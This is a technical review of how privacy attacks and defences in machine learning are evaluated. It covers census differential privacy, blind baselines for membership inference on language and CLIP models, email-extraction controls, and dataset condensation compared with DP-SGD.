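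These errors matter because US law requires electoral districts to have nearly equal populations. Kenny and colleagues used the data with an epsilon of 12.2 to draw 10,000 maps of Pennsylvania's congressional districts, all within 0.1% of equal population. When they checked the maps against the original counts, 9,915 exceeded that limit. Partly in response to an earlier version of their paper, the Bureau raised epsilon and changed its adjustments. The paper's main results therefore describe a test version of the data, not the final release.

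Other researchers were less worried. *Census TopDown* (Cohen, Duchin and colleagues, 2022) studied reconstructed Texas data and found that map-makers could still balance districts and detect racially polarised voting. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2024) compared millions of computer-generated plans for state legislatures. It found that strict legal thresholds can amplify the noise, but that Alabama's claim that differential privacy stops states from drawing fair lines "lacks support".

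Kenny and colleagues also tested whether the noise made it harder to predict people's race. They used a standard method that combines a person's name with the racial make-up of their block, and checked it against 5.8 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Measured by AUC, predictions were slightly better for most groups with an epsilon of 12.2 than with the original data, and slightly worse with an epsilon of 4.5. Individual predictions still changed. When Kenny and colleagues reran the analysis from a voting rights case in East Ramapo, New York, they identified fewer minority voters and fewer majority-minority districts with the noisy data.

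Abowd and colleagues reply that Kenny and colleagues confuse general inference with a breach of confidentiality, and that the noise should prevent only the breach. This is a valid defence of the noise, and Kenny and colleagues themselves accept that differential privacy should not stop statistical prediction.

In the warfarin study, most of the fall in attack success came from a less useful model. In the census, by contrast, the majority rule and the name-based method predict race about as well after the noise as before, while precision on the exposed group falls from 95% to 22%. Francis offered his finding as a criticism of the noise, and it is also evidence that the noise preserved one general pattern in the data. However, he found that the noise substantially distorts statistics for blocks with fewer than ten people.

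### Which data should the baseline use?

The usual non-member baseline for a data release removes the target's record, protects the remaining data in the same way, and runs the same attack. Francis and Wagner object that protection makes the baseline less accurate as well as the attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good predictor using the original data without the target's record would be right 80% of the time. After heavy protection, an attack is right for 65% of members and 55% of non-members. The usual baseline shows a ten-point gain, even though the attack is 15 points less accurate than the predictor.

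Francis and Wagner's own baseline, which runs on the original data minus the target, avoids this problem. It also doesn't require protecting the data again for every target, which Abowd and colleagues found would take too much computation. In practice, Francis and Wagner remove up to 1,000 targets at once and train one classifier on the rest.

Using the original data also prevents a developer from changing the baseline by changing the protection. But the ten-point gap in the example is still record-specific leakage, so an evaluator needs the baseline on the protected data too, to check whether the defence removed that leakage.

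A baseline built from the original data becomes too strong when relatives with the same answers remain in the data, because a predictor can copy them. This is a serious problem for census data, since a person's family often shares their race and address. Francis and Wagner recommend removing such dependent records or using a classifier that doesn't overfit, although their less overfitted classifier was about ten points less accurate.

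### Combining precision and recall

Francis and Wagner also want the score to reflect attacks that succeed on only a few people. Each attack ranks its guesses by confidence and may decline to answer for some targets, which lowers its recall, R. They combine this with its precision, P, in a precision-recall coefficient (PRC):

PRC = P × (1 − (log R / log 0.0001)³)

When recall is 0.0001 or lower, the PRC is R. The evaluator can change the exponent and the 0.0001 cut-off. With these settings, an attack that answers for 1% of people with 95% precision scores 0.83, the same as one that answers for everybody and is right 83% of the time.

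The evaluator calculates the PRC at several confidence cut-offs, keeps the best one for the attack and the best one for the baseline, and compares them in an anonymity loss coefficient (ALC):

ALC = (PRC of attack − PRC of baseline) / (1 − PRC of baseline)

Francis and Wagner treat an ALC below 0.5 as safe, from 0.5 to 0.75 as "at risk", and above 0.75 as serious. If an attack is right 60% of the time on everybody and the baseline is right 50% of the time, the ALC is 0.2, which is safe. If the attack's most confident 5% of guesses are right 95% of the time and the baseline has no similarly accurate subset, the ALC rises to about 0.83, which is serious.

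Francis and Wagner ran 8,883 attacks on nine datasets, protecting each dataset by swapping values within columns. The attacker found the released row most similar to the target and copied the missing value from it. With 80% of values swapped, the old and new measures both rated every attack safe. With 20% swapped, 24.2% of attacks moved from safe to at risk and 1.2% from safe to serious, while 1.5% moved the other way. The "over 25%" figure therefore applies only to weak protection.

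To separate the causes, they kept the new baseline but scored each attack on all its targets. Of all the attacks, 17.1% came out as safe on this version but as a risk on the full measure, so ignoring recall explains about two-thirds of the change. A stronger baseline can't explain the rest, because it can only lower the ALC for the same attack. One possibility is that their random forest classifier, the only baseline predictor in their software, did worse than the old baseline on some columns.

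The ALC for the census differs greatly depending on whether it covers the whole population or only the exposed group. For the whole population, the attack's 95% precision on 0.3% of people gives a PRC of about 0.71. Francis's majority rule, with almost 100% precision on 11% of people, gives about 0.99, so the ALC is negative and the 2010 tables look safe. But that 11% live in blocks where everyone has the same race and ethnicity, while the Bureau's exposed group consists of people who differ from their neighbours. The baseline's success on people in uniform blocks hides the leak about everyone else, so it matters here that the attack and the baseline succeed on different people, although Francis and Wagner say that it doesn't. They also allow an evaluator to score a chosen group of targets separately. Within the exposed group, the attack's PRC is about 0.95 and the proportional guess's is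 about 0.21, which gives an ALC of about 0.94, well into the serious range.

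## Membership tests on language and image models that can be passed without the model

The census dispute was about what an attacker could have guessed without the published tables. Membership inference avoids that dispute only if members and non-members come from the same population. A hospital can ensure this by setting aside random records before training. Researchers who attack a language model trained on web pages usually start after training has finished, and they often don't know which pages the developer used.

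Researchers collect the members and non-members separately. The members come from a source the developer probably used, such as old Wikipedia pages, and the non-members from one the developer could not have used, such as pages written after training ended. The two groups then differ in date as well as membership, so an attacker who can tell old pages from new ones can pass the test without the model.

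Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested attacks on models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, and found that the attacks barely beat guessing. They attributed the better scores in earlier work to mismatches between the training texts and the texts used for comparison, such as differences in date. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, found strong mismatches in all six datasets they checked. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how much an attacker can gain from such mismatches without using the model.

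### Attacks that read only the text

Das and colleagues built three "blind" attacks, which look at each passage and ignore the model.

- Date detection finds every date in a passage and guesses "member" if all of them fall before a cut-off. It goes wrong when a recent page mentions only old dates.
- The bag-of-words classifier counts the words in a passage, ignoring their order. It learns from 80% of the labelled members and non-members, and Das and colleagues test it on the other 20%.
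- Rare-word selection looks for words and short phrases that appear in many members and very few non-members. It guesses "member" if a passage contains any of them.

They ran these attacks on eight published datasets. The table shows seven, with the measure that earlier researchers had used for each.

| Members and non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA: Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and from 2023 on | True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
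| BookMIA: books that GPT-3 had memorised, and books first published from 2023 on | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal Wiki: Wikipedia pages from before March 2020 and after August 2023 | AUC | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Research preprints up to February 2023, and from March 2023 | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research preprints from February 2023 and from March 2023 | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
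| LAION-MI: image captions from two web collections | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg: old books added to the site before and after February 2019 | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of these mismatches survived careful attempts to remove them. The Gutenberg dataset contains only books published between 1850 and 1910, so members and non-members match on publication date. But the site had changed the format of the notice at the front of each book, and some links that used to end in ".htm" now end in ".html". For LAION-MI, the researchers made non-members by translating foreign captions into English, then kept a subset that was, on average, hard to tell from the members. A few members still contained Russian letters, which the translation software almost never produced. Even preprints one month apart differ. Papers from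 March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term from a conference with a March deadline.

The comparison is a little unfair to the published attacks, because two of the blind attacks learn from labelled members, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Date detection doesn't need them, and it still identified 52.3% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false-positive rate, more than the best published attack. Two other wins in the table disappeared under stricter tests. When Das and colleagues made sure that no author appeared in both the training and test parts of BookMIA, the blind AUC fell to 80.3%, below the published 88.0%. On the Gutenberg books without the formatting, the blind attack found 16.6% of members, just under the published 18.8%. Both scores are still far above chance, so the datasets are flawed even though the published attacks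 did better on them.

A high blind score means that nobody can tell from the published attacks' scores whether those attacks found leakage. There is some direct evidence that the attacks exploit dates, since their scores rose when Duan and colleagues widened the time gap between members and non-members.

### Testing a data-removal method on WikiMIA

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget some old Wikipedia pages without retraining it from scratch, which researchers call unlearning, and tests the result on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from WikiMIA. Before the removal, the best published attack flags 432 members and wrongly flags 50 non-members, so about 90% of the pages it flags are members. Random guessing would flag only 50 members with the same number of false positives. However, checking the dates would flag 523 members and the word counter would flag 947, again with 50 false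 positives. Neither method uses the model, so the attack's result alone doesn't show a serious leak.

Suppose the attack flags only 150 members after the removal (an invented number). The developer could report that unlearning had removed most of the leak, which may be true. But the removal may instead have damaged the model's general knowledge of events before 2017, so that pages about them no longer look more familiar than pages about 2023. It may also have made the model worse at predicting all kinds of text. The word counter still flags 947 members, since no change to the model can affect it.

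The developer could just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that a perfect removal had failed. The model may have learned about the same events from newspapers, so the attack might give the old pages a similar score even on a model never trained on them. Removing the pages perfectly could therefore leave the score near 432.

The right reference for the attack's 432 correct flags is the same attack on a model trained without the pages. If that model produced 400 correct flags, only 32 of the 432 would reflect the pages' presence in the training data. Subtracting the blind score gives 432 − 947, which is negative whether or not the model leaks, and the two attacks may succeed on different pages. Training a second large model is usually too expensive, so researchers have mostly tried to build better test sets.

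One published study tested whether watermarking a model's output affects membership inference. Das and colleagues say its results can't be trusted because it used mismatched datasets.

### Splitting a shuffled training set

The obvious fix is to choose members and non-members at random from the same collection. For this, Das and colleagues recommend models trained on the Pile, which has an official test set, or on DataComp and DataComp-LM, whose creators drew random subsets from much larger web collections.

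Even an official test set can be mismatched with the training data. Some of the open language models in the Pythia family were trained on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed, but the test set kept its duplicates. Removing test documents that also appear in the training data doesn't fully solve this. If both copies of a rare document land in the training set, deduplication leaves one, but if both land in the test set, both remain because this cleaning doesn't compare test documents with each other. On some test sets cleaned this way, a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86.

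Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, avoid the problem by using the order of training. Developers of open models remove duplicates, shuffle the data and train on it in the shuffled order, saving copies of the model along the way. Wang and colleagues take a saved copy and treat the data it had already seen as members and the data that came next as non-members. The shuffle makes the two groups alike. For Pythia, they used the copy saved at step 97,000, near the end of the first pass through the data, and drew non-members from the next 1,500 steps.

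Blind attacks, run first as a check, scored between 0.490 and 0.505 AUC. Six published attacks were then run on five Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All 30 scores fell between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above chance. On a larger open model, OLMo 7B, the best of five attacks reached 0.521, with a standard error of 0.013.

These tests used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so they probably could not distinguish an AUC of 0.52 from chance. One attack on the smallest Pythia model identified 2.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. That could be luck, since the tests covered 30 combinations, and the rate was lower on larger models. The tests also cover only models that have seen each passage about once. The finished Pythia models went through their data about one and a half times, so they may leak more.

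Jiang, Liu and Koyejo (2025), in *A Missing Testbed for LLM Pre-Training Membership Inference Attacks*, sample documents of all lengths uniformly from the training files. They remove duplicates within and between the member and non-member groups, at several levels of strictness, and run statistical tests for any remaining differences between them. Their testbed covers Pythia, OLMo and a model they trained themselves. It also includes separate datasets for sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia, which could reveal an attack that works on one kind of text but fails on average.

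### CLIP: from 98% to chance

CLIP is a model trained on pictures and their captions. It converts each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for a picture and its own caption similar. An attacker can guess that a pair was in the training data if its two lists are unusually similar.

Earlier evaluations took members from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, and non-members from other image collections. Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, repeated that test, then built a matched test from DataComp. He set aside random files as non-members before training a CLIP model on 400 million pairs, and processed members and non-members in the same way. The table gives AUC for models with the same architecture.

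| Attack | Mismatched groups | Matched groups |
|---|---|---|
| Blind: word counts in captions | 98.4% | 50.1% |
| Similarity of picture and caption | 75.9% | 51.1% |
| Similarity averaged over altered copies of the picture | 79.0% | 51.3% |
| Classifier trained on likely members | 93.5% | 50.1% |
| Similarity averaged while randomly switching off neurons | 98.3% | 52.6% |
| Gomez's attack on the model's errors and gradients | 88.8% | 53.5% |

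The two columns come from different models, but both learned from about 400 million pairs, and their average accuracy over 38 tasks was almost identical, at 56.2% and 56.3%. A loss of accuracy therefore can't explain why attack success fell so sharply, though some other difference between the models could in principle.

Gomez's own attack needs the model's parameters. It relies on training reducing both the model's error on a pair and the gradient, which measures how strongly that pair would still change the model. He reports that it is the only attack reliably above chance. But his margin of error for it is 0.6 points, and a similar margin around the neuron-switching attack's 52.6% would also exclude 50%, so that attack may have a weak signal too.

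The matched test can detect leakage when there is plenty of it. Gomez trained two smaller models on 4 million and 40 million pairs, again with 32 passes through the data. The simple similarity attack scored 94.1% on the smallest model, 62.5% on the middle one and 51.1% on the largest. He also derived a limit on the average gap in similarity between members and non-members:

gap ≤ 2ηTL/(τN)

N is the number of training pairs, T the number of passes and η the step size. L limits how fast similarity can change as the parameters change, and τ is a scaling constant. Ten times as much data should therefore shrink the gap about tenfold. The proof assumes that similarity for unseen pairs does not change during training. This is unrealistic because CLIP is useful only if it learns to match new pictures with captions. The measured gaps fell in proportion to 1/N, but across only three models.

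### Models with secret training data

Outsiders can't use any of these designs on a closed model. CheckMIABench needs the training data, saved copies of the model and the exact training order. Wang and colleagues point out that even Llama and Qwen, whose parameters anyone can download, don't come with all three. Gomez had to train his own CLIP models, and the largest took 70 hours on 128 processors.

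A reassuring result on an open model doesn't transfer easily to a company's model. In the CLIP experiments, changing only the amount of training data moved the same attack's result from 94% to 51%. An outsider who doesn't know how much data the company used, or how often it repeated each item, can't tell which result is closer to the truth for that company's model.

A model's developer could run a clean test by removing duplicates from the whole collection and then holding out a random part before training. Das and colleagues and Wang and colleagues ask developers to release such splits. Outsiders can at least run a blind attack on any test set they build and publish its score beside the model attack's. A blind score near 50% is reassuring but not conclusive, since a better classifier might still separate members from non-members.

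Stronger attacks may also succeed where weaker ones score at chance on a clean test. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, found that attacks on language models can succeed when the attacker trains shadow models, a method Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to include. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that combining weak signals over a whole dataset is much easier than judging one item. A publisher might therefore detect that a company trained on its archive even if no single article gives a clear answer. But the publisher would need comparable articles that the company didn't use, and a small mismatch between the two groups would add up just as a small leak would.

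### Email addresses a model could guess

Researchers also ask language models for personal details and count a correct answer as extracted training data. If a model completes "The email of Maria Rossi is" with mariarossi at Gmail, it may have memorised the address or followed a common pattern.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three models with public training data in 32 languages. They gave each model the text that came just before an email address or phone number in the training data and checked whether it produced the address or number. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, recovered 527 email addresses (1.08% of those tested) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%).

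Luo and colleagues then measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt, using the longest run of characters the two shared. On average, this run covered 90% of an email address the model recovered and 50% of one it didn't. Many recovered phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When they kept only the cases with less than half the answer in the prompt, the success rate fell close to zero. Prompts that gave only a person's name, sometimes with their phone number, recovered 172 email addresses. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, mostly similar to the person's name.

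Filtering out easy cases can also remove memorised addresses, because a model can memorise an address that is easy to guess. A better control is a set of 16,826 examples that Luo and colleagues collected in the same way, excluding any email address found in the training data. At every level of overlap, the model recovered these unseen addresses about as often as the ones it had trained on. This non-member baseline suggests that nearly all the apparent extraction was guessing. Successes were rare in both groups, though, so the comparison could miss a small amount of memorisation.

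It could also miss a few exposed individuals. The largest model recovered three items that look more like memorisation: a Belarusian email address that had no overlap with the prompt, and an English and a Swedish phone number with overlaps of only 20% and 33%.

Other models may memorise more. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes giving GPT-J-6B, an older open model, a blank email header 5,000 times. The replies contained 374 distinct addresses from the Enron company emails in its training data. The prompt named nobody, so it gave no clues to the addresses. A model that knows Enron's address format could still guess some real ones by combining common names. Counting the replies' matches with real Enron addresses missing from the training data would show how many it could guess this way.

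Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn this kind of control into a formal test for any text. They score a passage by the probability that the model produces it after a given prompt, and score N similar passages that the model never saw in the same way. The test then calculates

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

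If p is below a chosen false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, they conclude that the model memorised the passage. They tried this on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from 2024, after its training data ended. The model correctly completed the next ten tokens (words or pieces of words) for 7.54% of the training passages, compared with an estimated 1.84% for unseen passages. Guessing therefore accounted for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. For endings of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% was based on a single supposedly unseen passage, which turned out to be in the training data.

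This test separates the groups by date, as WikiMIA does. If text from 2024 is harder to predict because it describes new events, the 1.84% is too low and the test overstates memorisation. The time gap is much shorter than WikiMIA's six years. The longer test is more convincing because familiarity with a topic is unlikely to produce 50 exact tokens.

The method needs only some texts that the developer is known to have used, not the full training set. Cooper and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 70B by comparing books from its training data with newer books by the same authors. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost none of another novel, *Killer Instinct*. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. A defence judged only by whether text comes out in a realistic number of attempts could look complete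 while most of the memorised text remained in the model.

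## Dataset condensation compared with training on a random one per cent

Even with well-matched members and non-members, a membership test can mislead if researchers score a defence on one set of records and its baseline on another. This happened in 2022 with dataset condensation, also called dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one that should train a model nearly as well. Condensation was meant to save computing time, but Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) argued in *Privacy for Free* that it also protects the people in the original data. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences.

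### How condensation works

The method they studied most closely is distribution matching. For each category of images, it works like this:

1. Start with a few synthetic images, which are either random noise or copies of real training images.
2. Run the real and the synthetic images through a network with random, untrained parameters, and average the outputs of each group.
3. Adjust the pixels of the synthetic images to bring the two averages closer.
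4. Repeat with many other random networks, then train the final classifier on the synthetic images alone.

A real photograph affects the result only through an average over thousands of photographs, so removing one should change very little. Dong and colleagues proved this for a simplified version with linear networks, where

synthetic image = starting image − average starting image + average real image

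Removing one of n real photographs moves each synthetic image by at most a constant divided by n. "Privacy for Free" concludes that the effect on the trained model shrinks in proportion to m/n, where m is the number of synthetic images.

The argument doesn't cover photographs that the developer copies as starting images, and Dong and colleagues found that these stay exposed. Their privacy claim is about condensation that starts from noise. On CIFAR-10, an attack on a model trained on images condensed from noise had an advantage over chance of 1.06 ± 1.20%, compared with 92.8 ± 5.31% for a model trained on a small random sample of the real photographs.

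### The baseline faced a different test

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) pointed out in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* that the two numbers come from different tests. For condensation, Dong and colleagues split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half, condensed one half (the members) and asked the attacker to tell the halves apart. For the random sample, they tested the attacker only on the sampled images and an equal number of other images from the member half, which they counted as non-members. They disclosed the change, writing that they "vary a little bit the attack setting".

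Suppose a pool has 500 members and 500 non-members, and the developer trains on five of the members. The attacker recognises those five with certainty and answers "non-member" for everyone else.

| | Test used for the random sample | Test used for condensation |
|---|---|---|
| Records tested | The 5 trained on and 5 other members | All 500 members and 500 non-members |
| Correct answers | 10 of 10 | 505 of 1,000 |
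| Advantage over chance | 100% | 1% |

The model and the attack are the same in both columns. The model trained on half the records in the first test and one in 200 in the second. When this share, called the base rate, is low, an attack that can recognise only trained-on records has few to find. The meaning of "member" also changes, so "non-member" is the correct answer for the five other members in the first test but the wrong one in the second.

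When Carlini and colleagues ran the second test on a model trained on a random 1% of the data, the attack's advantage was 1.6%. Its advantage against condensation was 1.06 ± 1.20%, which is not significantly lower.

### The largest advantage possible

Let f be the share of members that the developer trains on. The attack flags a share a of them as members. The model has never seen the other members, so the attack can't tell them from non-members and flags both groups at the same rate, b. The advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate:

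advantage = [f × a + (1 − f) × b] − b = f × (a − b)

This can't exceed f on average, however good the attack is. If the developer trains on 1% of the members, the ceiling is 1%.

Carlini and colleagues give the ceiling as 2%, but they describe the baseline as a random 1% of the members, which implies a ceiling of 1%. A 2% ceiling would be right for 1% of the whole pool, because that is 500 of the 50,000 images, or 2% of the 25,000 members. The numbers fit this second reading better. Dong and colleagues also define their 1% as a share of the members, but in one experiment they equate it with 50 images per category, or 500 in total. If a − b is the 92.8% from the narrower test, the formula predicts an advantage of 0.9% for 250 images and 1.9% for 500. The measured 1.6% is closer to the second, but a single run on 50,000 records has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the result isn't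 conclusive. The criticism holds under either reading, since 92.8% is far above both ceilings.

Even with the corrected figure, a random sample isn't a good defence, because the people in it are almost fully exposed. The average looks harmless only because the developer never used about 98% of the members. An attacker who recognised nearly all of the sample with few mistakes would find close to 2% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, about 20 times as many as by guessing. For condensation from noise, Dong and colleagues found that a strong attack did about as well as guessing at such low false-positive rates. Condensation may therefore protect the most exposed people much better than a random sample does, a difference that the average advantage doesn't measure.

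*CoLA* (2026) distinguishes whether the model trained on a record from whether the record was in the collection from which the developer chose the training data. The tests did not distinguish the two. If the developer chooses at random, the rejected records do not affect the model, but if the developer chooses by some score, the choice itself can reveal which records were considered.

Dong and colleagues made one like-for-like comparison, running the narrower test on condensation that started from real images. On CIFAR-10, the attack's advantage was 64.2% for condensation and 92.8% for the random sample. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, condensation was much more vulnerable, with an advantage of 83.7% compared with 21.0% for the random sample.

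### What condensation costs in accuracy

A random sample of the same size is also a weak baseline for accuracy. Dong and colleagues found that condensed images trained more accurate classifiers than the same number of real ones. Carlini and colleagues give no accuracy for their random 1% and compare condensation with DP-SGD instead.

| Training method, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy | Epsilon | Advantage over chance |
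|---|---|---|---|
| Condensation | 59% | None | 1.06 ± 1.2% |
| DP-SGD, same network | 61% | 8 | 2.8 ± 0.8% |
| DP-SGD, same network | 77% | Over 5,000 | 3.0 ± 1.0% |
| DP-SGD, earlier published model | 64% | 2 | Under 0.8% |
| DP-SGD, later published model | 66% | 2 | Under 0.8% |

The best classifiers trained on all the data exceed 96% accuracy, so condensation gives up at least 37 points of accuracy for its privacy. Dong and colleagues meant "free" more narrowly, in that a developer who is already condensing data to save time also gets privacy.

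Carlini and colleagues overstate the case when they write that condensation is "strictly dominated" by DP-SGD. On the same network, the attack's measured advantage is 1.7 to 1.9 points lower against condensation than against the two DP-SGD models, but the combined uncertainty is about 1.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The accuracy gap between 59% and 61% is also small, and the table has no error bars for accuracy. The gap between 59% and 77% is real, but the 77% model has an epsilon above 5,000, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. The attack had nearly the same advantage against that model as against the one with an epsilon of 8, which suggests that average advantage is too coarse a measure for this comparison.

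The two published models are more accurate and have a meaningful guarantee, but they use a different network from condensation. Their "under 0.8%" is also hard to interpret. *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models* (2026) gives a limit on membership advantage that matches the label DP bound, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. At an epsilon of 2, that limit is about 76%, so the 0.8% can't come from the guarantee alone, and Carlini and colleagues describe no attack on these two models.

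The table supports the more modest conclusion that DP-SGD can match or beat condensation's accuracy while also giving a formal privacy guarantee. None of the measurements show that condensation is safer than DP-SGD.

### One extra photograph

Dong and colleagues also reported an "empirical epsilon" of 2.30 for condensation. This is the natural logarithm of an attack's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate, so the ratio was about ten. They then compared condensation with data generators whose epsilons are formal privacy guarantees. On FashionMNIST, a classifier trained on condensed data reached 85% accuracy, compared with 52% to 55% for classifiers trained on the same number of images from generators with epsilons of 2 and 10.

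As in the label audits, an attack gives only a lower bound on epsilon. Dong and colleagues acknowledged that their figure was not the true epsilon, but used it as a measure of protection. Carlini and colleagues object that the figure comes from a single point on the ROC curve, has no confidence interval, and is an average. Suppose an attack identifies every member in one tenth of the population with no false alarms and tosses a coin for everyone else. Its true-positive rate is 55% and its false-positive rate 45%, which gives an empirical epsilon of only 0.2, although a tenth of the population has no protection.

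To test a worst case, Carlini and colleagues removed all but one image from one CIFAR-10 category. They made a second dataset, identical except for one more image in that category. They condensed each dataset many times, starting from noise, and trained classifiers on the results. An attacker who queried a classifier with the extra image could tell which dataset had been condensed to train it 100% of the time. A differentially private method with a small epsilon would have made the two datasets nearly indistinguishable.

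Differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, even one with a category of two images, which nobody would condense. The result also follows from Dong and colleagues' own argument, since each photograph in an average of two has a weight of a half. A hospital with only a couple of patients who had a rare operation would be in a similar position.

Carlini and colleagues also found the theory unconvincing. The proof covers a linear version of condensation, which only shifts the starting images so that their average matches that of the real images. When Dong and colleagues made images this way from noise, classifiers trained on them reached about 27% accuracy, so the method in the proof is much less useful than the one that reaches 59%. The proof also assumes that training picks a model at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the model's total error rises. If the error on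 each example has a limited range, this is already a standard differentially private procedure, so the proof assumes much of the privacy it is meant to establish.

### Later tests of condensation

The most careful retest is by Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* They used 500 mislabelled images as canaries and condensed CIFAR-10 to 1,000 images per category, far more than before, to get more accurate models. They tested distribution matching and trajectory matching. In trajectory matching, the synthetic images steer a network through the same sequence of parameters as the real data.

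| Method and starting images | Test accuracy | Canaries identified at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching, private images | 84.3% | 18.0% |
| Distribution matching, noise | 72.5% | 0.24% |
| Distribution matching, images from another dataset | 75.0% | 0.18% |
| Trajectory matching, private images | 81.8% | 1.5% |
| Trajectory matching, images from another dataset | 80.4% | 0.18% |
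| DP-SGD | 83.3% | 0.40% |

When distribution matching started from private images, it barely hid them. The attack identified 88.9% of the canaries used as starting images and 0.16% of the others, which is close to the rate expected from guessing. One image in five was a starting image, and a fifth of 88.9% is 17.8%, almost exactly the overall rate. As with the random sample, the overall rate is roughly the share of images used multiplied by the attack's success rate on them.

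Zhao and Zhang conclude that no method they tested beats DP-SGD. This is clear for condensation from private images, because DP-SGD is about as accurate and leaks much less. The comparison is closer for trajectory matching from another dataset, which is three points less accurate and leaks slightly less, but took about 100 times as long to train. Trajectory matching from private images scored only 1.5% on the attack, which missed that the synthetic images visibly resembled the private ones.

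Training on a random 20,000 of the 50,000 images gave 90.6% accuracy, and the sample contained about 40% of the canaries. If the attack recognises nearly all of those, it finds about 40% of all canaries. DP-SGD tuned to 90.4% accuracy exposed 9.3%. Training on the images that a network repeatedly forgets raised accuracy to 92.6%, but this selection included 74% of all canaries, and the attack identified 73%.

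*Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports far more leakage from trajectory matching. The attacker trains a network on the released synthetic images and feeds the outputs of all its layers to a classifier that guesses membership. For one recent method, DATM, the attack identified 71% to 78% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, whereas Zhao and Zhang found 1.3% for the same method on canaries that should have been easier to identify. Some of the gap may come from the stronger attack, but the set-up is also a concern. Chen and colleagues took extra images from CINIC-10, which mixes in pictures from another collection, and describe using CIFAR-10 images held out of the condensation as member examples. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise which collection an image came from. A blind attack on the same images would help to show whether it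 did.

Other researchers have added differential privacy to condensation itself. The advantage over DP-SGD is that once the synthetic images are released, anyone can train on them repeatedly without weakening the guarantee. In *DP-GENG* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 50 images per category gave 55.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 1 and 65.5% at 10, compared with 63.0% for ordinary distribution matching. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, an attack identified 0.10% and 0.14% of members respectively, compared with 0.82% without the guarantee. Two older private methods resisted the attack equally well at an epsilon of 1, but their accuracy was only 35.9% and 42.6%. DP-GENG therefore improves on them in accuracy, partly because it uses image generators pretrained on public data.

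## Five training defences compared with DP-SGD at equal accuracy

The later tests of condensation compared it with DP-SGD models of roughly the same accuracy. Most evaluations of privacy defences don't do this. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, for example, the DP-SGD model has 61% test accuracy, while most of the models it is compared with have about 87% or more. The study used Purchase100 (the shopping records) and two simple membership attacks, which look for records with a low error or a very confident prediction.

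| Training method, Purchase100 | Test accuracy | Attack AUC | Advantage over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5% | 57.3% | 13.9 points |
| Early stopping | 89.6% | 55.1% | 10.4 points |
| Moderate weight penalty | 88.4% | 52.2% | 4.9 points |
| Weight penalty and light dropout | 87.1% | 51.9% | 3.7 points |
| Strong weight penalty | 76.2% | 50.9% | 1.7 points |
| Label smoothing | 88.5% | 59.4% | 16.4 points |
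| DP-SGD, epsilon of 2.38 | 61.2% | 50.4% | 0.7 points |

A weight penalty discourages large parameters, dropout switches off random neurons during training, and label smoothing replaces each label with a slightly uncertain one. All three are ordinary ways to reduce overfitting.

One method ranks above another in this table only when it is both more accurate and harder to attack. Early stopping ranks above label smoothing and training without a defence, and the moderate weight penalty also ranks above training without a defence. DP-SGD leaks least but is the least accurate, so it can't be ranked against any other method. A developer who needs 85% accuracy can rule out this DP-SGD model, but can't tell from the table whether DP-SGD tuned to 87% would leak more or less than a weight penalty with dropout.

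The same study's CIFAR-10 results include two defences with nearly equal accuracy. DP-SGD reached 59.6% test accuracy with an attack AUC of 50.0%, and a very strong weight penalty reached 59.7% with an AUC of 50.1%. So at that accuracy, DP-SGD did no better against the attack than a penalty heavy enough to degrade the network. But both AUCs are at chance, and because AUC averages over all records, it can't show whether one method protects unusual records better.

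*From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a company trains several models on the same people's data. It used three models trained on face photographs, one to estimate age, one to classify gender and one to classify race. An attacker who combined the outputs of all three reached an AUC of 0.879. DP-SGD with an epsilon of about 635 reduced the AUC to 0.550 and, according to the paper, lowered accuracy by 4.6 points.

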